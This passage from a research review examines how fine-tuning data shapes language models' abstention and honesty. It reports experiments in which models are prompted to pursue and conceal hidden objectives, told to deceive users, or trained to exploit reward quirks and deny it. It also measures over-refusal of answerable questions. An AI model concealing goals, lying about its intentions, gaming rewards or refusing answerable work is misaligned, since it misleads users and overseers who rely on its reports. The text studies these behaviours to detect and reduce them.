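In the first training set, passages that contained the answer were about the question's subject, and passages that didn't were about something else. The model could therefore get nearly every training example right by checking whether the question and passage share a subject, without looking for the answer. This shortcut also works on random pairings, but when a passage about Joffrey lacks the answer, it leads the model to answer anyway, and abstention falls to about 1%.

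The shortcut doesn't explain the results on the passages about Gleeson, which are off-topic and should have led to abstention every time. Abdumalikov and colleagues suspect that memory interferes, because the model already associates Gleeson with the role and finds his name in the passage. In a related test, models picked the familiar right answer out of an unhelpful passage 71% of the time. When the researchers replaced that answer with a wrong name, the models picked the wrong name 60% of the time.

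People wrote each unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 to fit a particular passage, so a question and passage sharing a subject no longer shows that the passage contains the answer. Adding these examples, known as hard negatives, to the training data removed the failure in both sizes of T5.

The evidence that training on random pairings fails is stronger than the evidence that adding SQuAD 2.0 questions fixes the problem. A model that abstains on 98% of random pairings and 1% of related ones has clearly learned the wrong rule. But none of the passages in the table contained the answer, so a model that declined every question would have scored 100%, and Abdumalikov and colleagues don't report accuracy on answerable questions. They also seem to have added only the unanswerable part of SQuAD 2.0, which could teach the model to decline anything that resembles SQuAD. The *Minecraft* questions of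 Thakur and colleagues were hard in the same sense, and Trust-Align 3B scored high on them but also refused many answerable questions.

### Tracing abstention to individual examples

Ordinary fine-tuning data aren't written to teach abstention, but some of the examples affect it anyway. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for those examples using training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a behaviour. They scored each example z with an influence function,

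$$\mathcal{I}_f(z)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\theta),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, 𝓛 for the training loss on z, and H for the curvature of the total loss. The behaviour f is the average log-probability that the model gives to abstaining responses on 300 unanswerable questions. The term −H⁻¹∇𝓛 is the direction in which the weights would move if z counted slightly more in training, and multiplying it by the gradient of f gives the resulting change in abstention. A positive score therefore predicts that giving the example more weight makes the model abstain more.

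Luo and colleagues ranked 64,000 examples from the open data used to fine-tune Tülu 3 and took 1,600 from each end of the ranking. One example near the top asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because she is fictional. One near the bottom asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them fluently. The researchers then changed the selected examples in one of four ways and trained the model again from the same starting point:

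- They deleted the examples.
- They doubled the examples' weight in training.
- They kept the questions but replaced the responses with statements of ignorance, drawn from a pool of 80.
- They kept the questions but replaced the responses with statements of willingness to help, drawn from a pool of 20.

As a control, they made the same changes to 1,600 random examples. They used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on questions from AbstentionBench.

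Deleting or doubling the examples had weak effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting them to express ignorance reliably raised abstention, and rewriting them to express willingness reliably lowered it. Both effects were larger than when random examples were rewritten the same way. The effect grew as the number of rewritten examples increased from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200.

The published scores also allow a check on whether the models got better at choosing when to abstain. If u is the share of unanswerable questions in the test, R the share of these that the model declines, and F the share of answerable questions it declines, then

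$$\text{accuracy}=uR+(1-u)(1-F),\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{uR}{uR+(1-u)F}.$$

Solving these two equations gives F. The results are approximate because the implied u varies from 43% to 48% across rows. Each cell below gives R and F in per cent, then the AUROC of the decision to answer. The last column uses whichever end of the ranking raised abstention more, which was the bottom for every model except Gemma.

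| Model | Original data | 1,600 random examples rewritten | 1,600 selected examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 35 / 14 / 0.61 | 39 / 16 / 0.61 | 49 / 25 / 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48 / 13 / 0.67 | 48 / 19 / 0.64 | 63 / 27 / 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42 / 13 / 0.65 | 47 / 15 / 0.66 | 63 / 30 / 0.67 |
| OLMo2 7B | 47 / 11 / 0.68 | 50 / 15 / 0.68 | 63 / 25 / 0.69 |

Rewriting 2.5% of the data raised abstention on unanswerable questions by 14 to 21 points, but it also roughly doubled the share of answerable questions that the models declined. AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.02. These figures suggest that the rewritten examples mostly made the models more cautious. Luo and colleagues call the extra refusals a minor penalty and point to a better F1 score, but F1 can rise just because a model declines more often.

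Abstention also carried over much better to new questions of the kinds used for the ranking than to other kinds. Most of the 300 questions used for the ranking had no known answer or contained a false premise, and abstention rose most on new questions of these two kinds. On questions with a missing detail, rewriting the selected examples didn't consistently beat rewriting random ones. Luo and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is precise.

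Rewriting the responses as statements of ignorance added little when the researchers selected examples with a probe for unanswerable questions instead of the influence function. Many of those questions probably already had an abstaining response, so fewer responses needed correcting than among the examples near the bottom of the influence ranking.

### Admitting mistakes and disclosing hidden goals

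Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a method they call self-report fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors, then tested whether it would reveal a secret. Their training set had 385 school-level questions, each used in two short conversations. In one, the assistant answers correctly and, when the user asks whether the answer was true, says yes. In the other, it answers wrongly and, when asked, says the answer was false. They trained the model on everything the assistant says in these 770 conversations, including the wrong answers.

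The tests were very different. GPT-4.1 worked on a task for a user, with instructions in its prompt to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. In one task, it tutored a student and tried to get the student's email address. In another, it booked travel for a group and had to choose American Airlines even though the flights cost far more. Each task took 20 to 150 turns, and afterwards the researchers asked the model about its objectives.

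The trained model nearly always admitted having a hidden objective, with an F1 of 0.98, while the untrained model always denied it. In control runs without a hidden objective, the trained model falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. When the prompt also supplied an innocent cover story, the trained model revealed the same share of details in three of the four tasks.

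This training carried over from school questions to long tasks with tools, much further than in any abstention experiment. Interrogation worked best when it began with a multiple-choice question, which is close to the yes-or-no exchange in training. Open questions such as "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials and refusals. Before the interrogation, the model still pursued the hidden objective about as successfully as it did without the training.

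Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) obtained a smaller gain with different data in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They trained on conversations in which a prompt tells the assistant to deceive people, for example by playing down grinding brakes as a car mechanic, but the assistant answers honestly when the user asks about its intentions. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test absent from the training. In three of the five, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about something specific, and honesty training on unrelated subjects reduced that lying too.

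Both training sets contain dishonest behaviour for the honest response to correct, which seems to be necessary. GPT-4.1 readily admits a wrong answer even without training, unless its prompt tells it to conceal the error, so practising the admission alone teaches it little. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that self-report fine-tuning doesn't work if the model practises only the admissions and never the false answers. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that rewriting achieves little where the responses are already abstentions.

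### Whose mistakes the model admits

Having a model practise false answers has an obvious drawback. In August 2026, Chaurasia and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original method, published an attempt to avoid this by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 already makes.

They sampled ten answers from GPT-4.1 to each MMLU-Pro question and kept those it got right between 40% and 80% of the time. In one training set, the false answer was an option the model never chose, and in the other it was one of the model's own wrong answers. The questions, conversation format and amount of training were the same in both.

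To measure side effects of the training, they used SimpleQA questions that the untrained model had answered correctly. To measure honesty, they presented a right or wrong answer as the model's own, told the model to argue for it and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer was true. The confession gap is the rate of confession after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones, in percentage points.

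| Measure | Untrained | False answers the model never gives | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on questions it had answered correctly | 9% | 48% | 11% |
| Confession gap when told to conceal | 5 | 48 | 5 |
| Rejects a wrong answer it never gives | – | 89% | 89% |
| Rejects one of its own wrong answers | – | 27% | 47% |

(Chaurasia and colleagues also give the untrained model's error rate as essentially 0%. The original training set from *Spilling the Beans* led to 43% errors.)

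Training the model on its own mistakes preserved its accuracy, but its honesty no longer carried over to new tasks. Under pressure to conceal, this version did no better than the model without the training. On two of the hidden-objective tasks, it scored far lower than the version trained on answers the model hadn't written, which came close to the maximum score.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for why honesty transferred less when a model was trained on its own mistakes, and their results supported neither. The first was that a model believes its own mistakes, so calling them false teaches it nothing about honesty. If so, training on wrong answers the model rarely gives should work better than training on ones it gives often. But a training set of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 gave in 13% of samples on average produced nearly the same results on the hidden-objective test as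 a set of wrong answers it gave in 65%. The second explanation was that the model had learned a narrow habit of rejecting its own answers. The last two rows of the table rule this out, since the version trained on its own mistakes rejected foreign wrong answers as often as the other version did. It also rejected its own wrong answers more often, but its honesty transferred less.

Their remaining guess is that a habit of reporting in line with the model's own beliefs carries over, and that confessing matters less. This would fit the other results. When the model is made to give a false answer that it never gives on its own, it contradicts what it knows, so admitting the answer is false corrects a lie. A wrong answer that it gives in 13% of samples is still an honest error, and hiding an objective is more like lying than like being wrong. But the guess is hard to test, because the foreign answers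 differ from the model's own in source and in how strongly the model believes them. The results also come from one closed model and mostly from one random seed.

None of this is a reason to build abstention training from errors the model would never make, because those errors are weak evidence of which questions it can't answer.

### Many topics, and one that didn't transfer

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained a model to review its own responses. They put the reviewer in a LoRA adapter that is off while the model answers and switches on afterwards, so the training can't damage the answers. The review ends in a pass or fail verdict.

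To make the training data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two prompts each, one neutral and one that encouraged a fault, such as flattering the author of a weak essay. The model answered both prompts, and Claude could compare the responses when it wrote the review. The data covered 11 topics, including flattery, oversimplification, unethical instructions and fabricated statistics.

Dietz and colleagues then trained on some topics and tested on the rest. For Qwen3 14B, the reviewer's accuracy was 93.9% on the trained topics and 90.6% on the held-out ones. The accuracy of a linear probe on the model's activations fell more than twice as much, from 88.2% to 81.0%. This is another case in which a probe transferred worse than a fine-tuned model.

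The exception was fabricated statistics, which reviewers were very bad at detecting unless the training included that topic. Dietz and colleagues suggest that in the other topics the model knowingly acts against the user's interests, but that it can make up a number without internally representing it as false. If so, the reviewer has nothing to report. The firm errors in Yax and colleagues' experiments raise the same difficulty. Of the 11 topics, fabricated statistics is the closest to abstention. Training a model to report flattery and rule-breaking doesn't by itself teach it to recognise what it doesn't know.

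In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz and colleagues conclude that training on a sufficiently varied set of topics is enough for honesty to carry over to new ones. They compared trained topics with held-out ones, though, so their results don't show that many topics work better than few. Hopkins and colleagues found that adding more types of lie to a detector's training didn't improve its transfer. The results may differ because every topic in *Split Personality Training* went through the same process, with a prompt, a response and a review by Claude, so the held-out topics were familiar in form. The types of lie that Hopkins and colleagues used differed in both form and subject.

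Dietz and colleagues also tested whether it matters which model wrote the responses under review. Their main test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in its reward and to deny doing so. Before the reviewer's training, it never admitted this. A reviewer trained on responses from an ordinary Llama 3.3 reached 96.0% accuracy, as did a second trained on the altered model's own responses. It's hard to conclude much from this tie, because the second reviewer trained on only seven topics, without the four closest to the test. Any benefit from using the model's own responses may have made up for the missing topics. The researchers also trained each version only once.

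### Ordinary chat data as a control

Fine-tuning can make a model more honest for reasons unrelated to honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this in its study of open Chinese models trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Qwen3 models often give false answers about these subjects but occasionally give correct ones, so they have the knowledge.

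The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on honesty data from Wang and colleagues and from Dietz and colleagues, none of which mentioned the censored subjects. A separate model rated each response from 0 to 100 for factual accuracy and completeness. With the best honesty data, the share of relevant facts that the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave over ten responses to each question rose from 26% to 73%.

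As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and responses not specifically about honesty. This also raised the honesty scores, though less than the best honesty data did. When they kept Alpaca's questions but had DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model, write the responses, the gain disappeared, so chat practice alone can't explain it. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original responses may have passed on the values of the non-Chinese model that wrote them.

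The comparison between training sets is fragile because it uses only ten development questions. The score also rewards completeness, so a model can score higher just by writing more. But the control shows why a rise in honesty after fine-tuning isn't by itself evidence that the honest content caused it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* uses shuffled confidence targets to guard against the same mistake in calibration.

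Casademunt and colleagues also found that honesty data generally worked better when the Qwen models had written the responses than when Claude had. Chaurasia and colleagues got better transfer from answers the model hadn't written itself, but they changed only the false answer that the model admits. Casademunt and colleagues changed all the assistant's responses, including the honest ones the model trains on, and a model may learn more easily from text in its own style. It may therefore help to use the model's own text for the honest responses but not for the false answers.

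### Ranking the properties by strength of evidence

The order below reflects how well the experiments isolate each property, how many models they cover and how large the effects are.

1. **Hard unanswerable examples.** A single change to the data moved abstention from 1% to nearly 100% in both sizes of T5. The size of the effect puts this first, even though nobody measured how many good answers the remedy cost.
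2. **The responses paired with unanswerable questions.** Luo and colleagues used four models, random controls and several amounts of rewriting. The effect on how often models abstain is well established, but the effect on how well they choose when to abstain is close to zero.
3. **Closeness to the test questions.** Experiments from Kamath and colleagues to Yax and colleagues agree that nearer data transfer better, but most of them changed several kinds of distance at once.
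4. **Mixing tasks and answer lengths.** Combining two confidence tasks helped one of Steyvers and colleagues' two models throughout and the other only in part. The data for short and long answers in *UNCLE* also differed in wording and subject.
5. **A dishonest response to correct.** Two successful training sets have this property, and removing it made one of them ineffective. The evidence concerns lies and hidden goals, so it applies to abstention only by analogy.
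6. **The source of the false answers.** The gap that Chaurasia and colleagues found is large, but it comes from one model and has no confirmed explanation.
7. **The number of topics.** Training on varied topics carried over to new ones in one experiment, while adding types of lie didn't help in another.
8. **Honest content as opposed to ordinary chat.** The only direct comparison here uses ten questions, and the ordinary chat data produced part of the gain.
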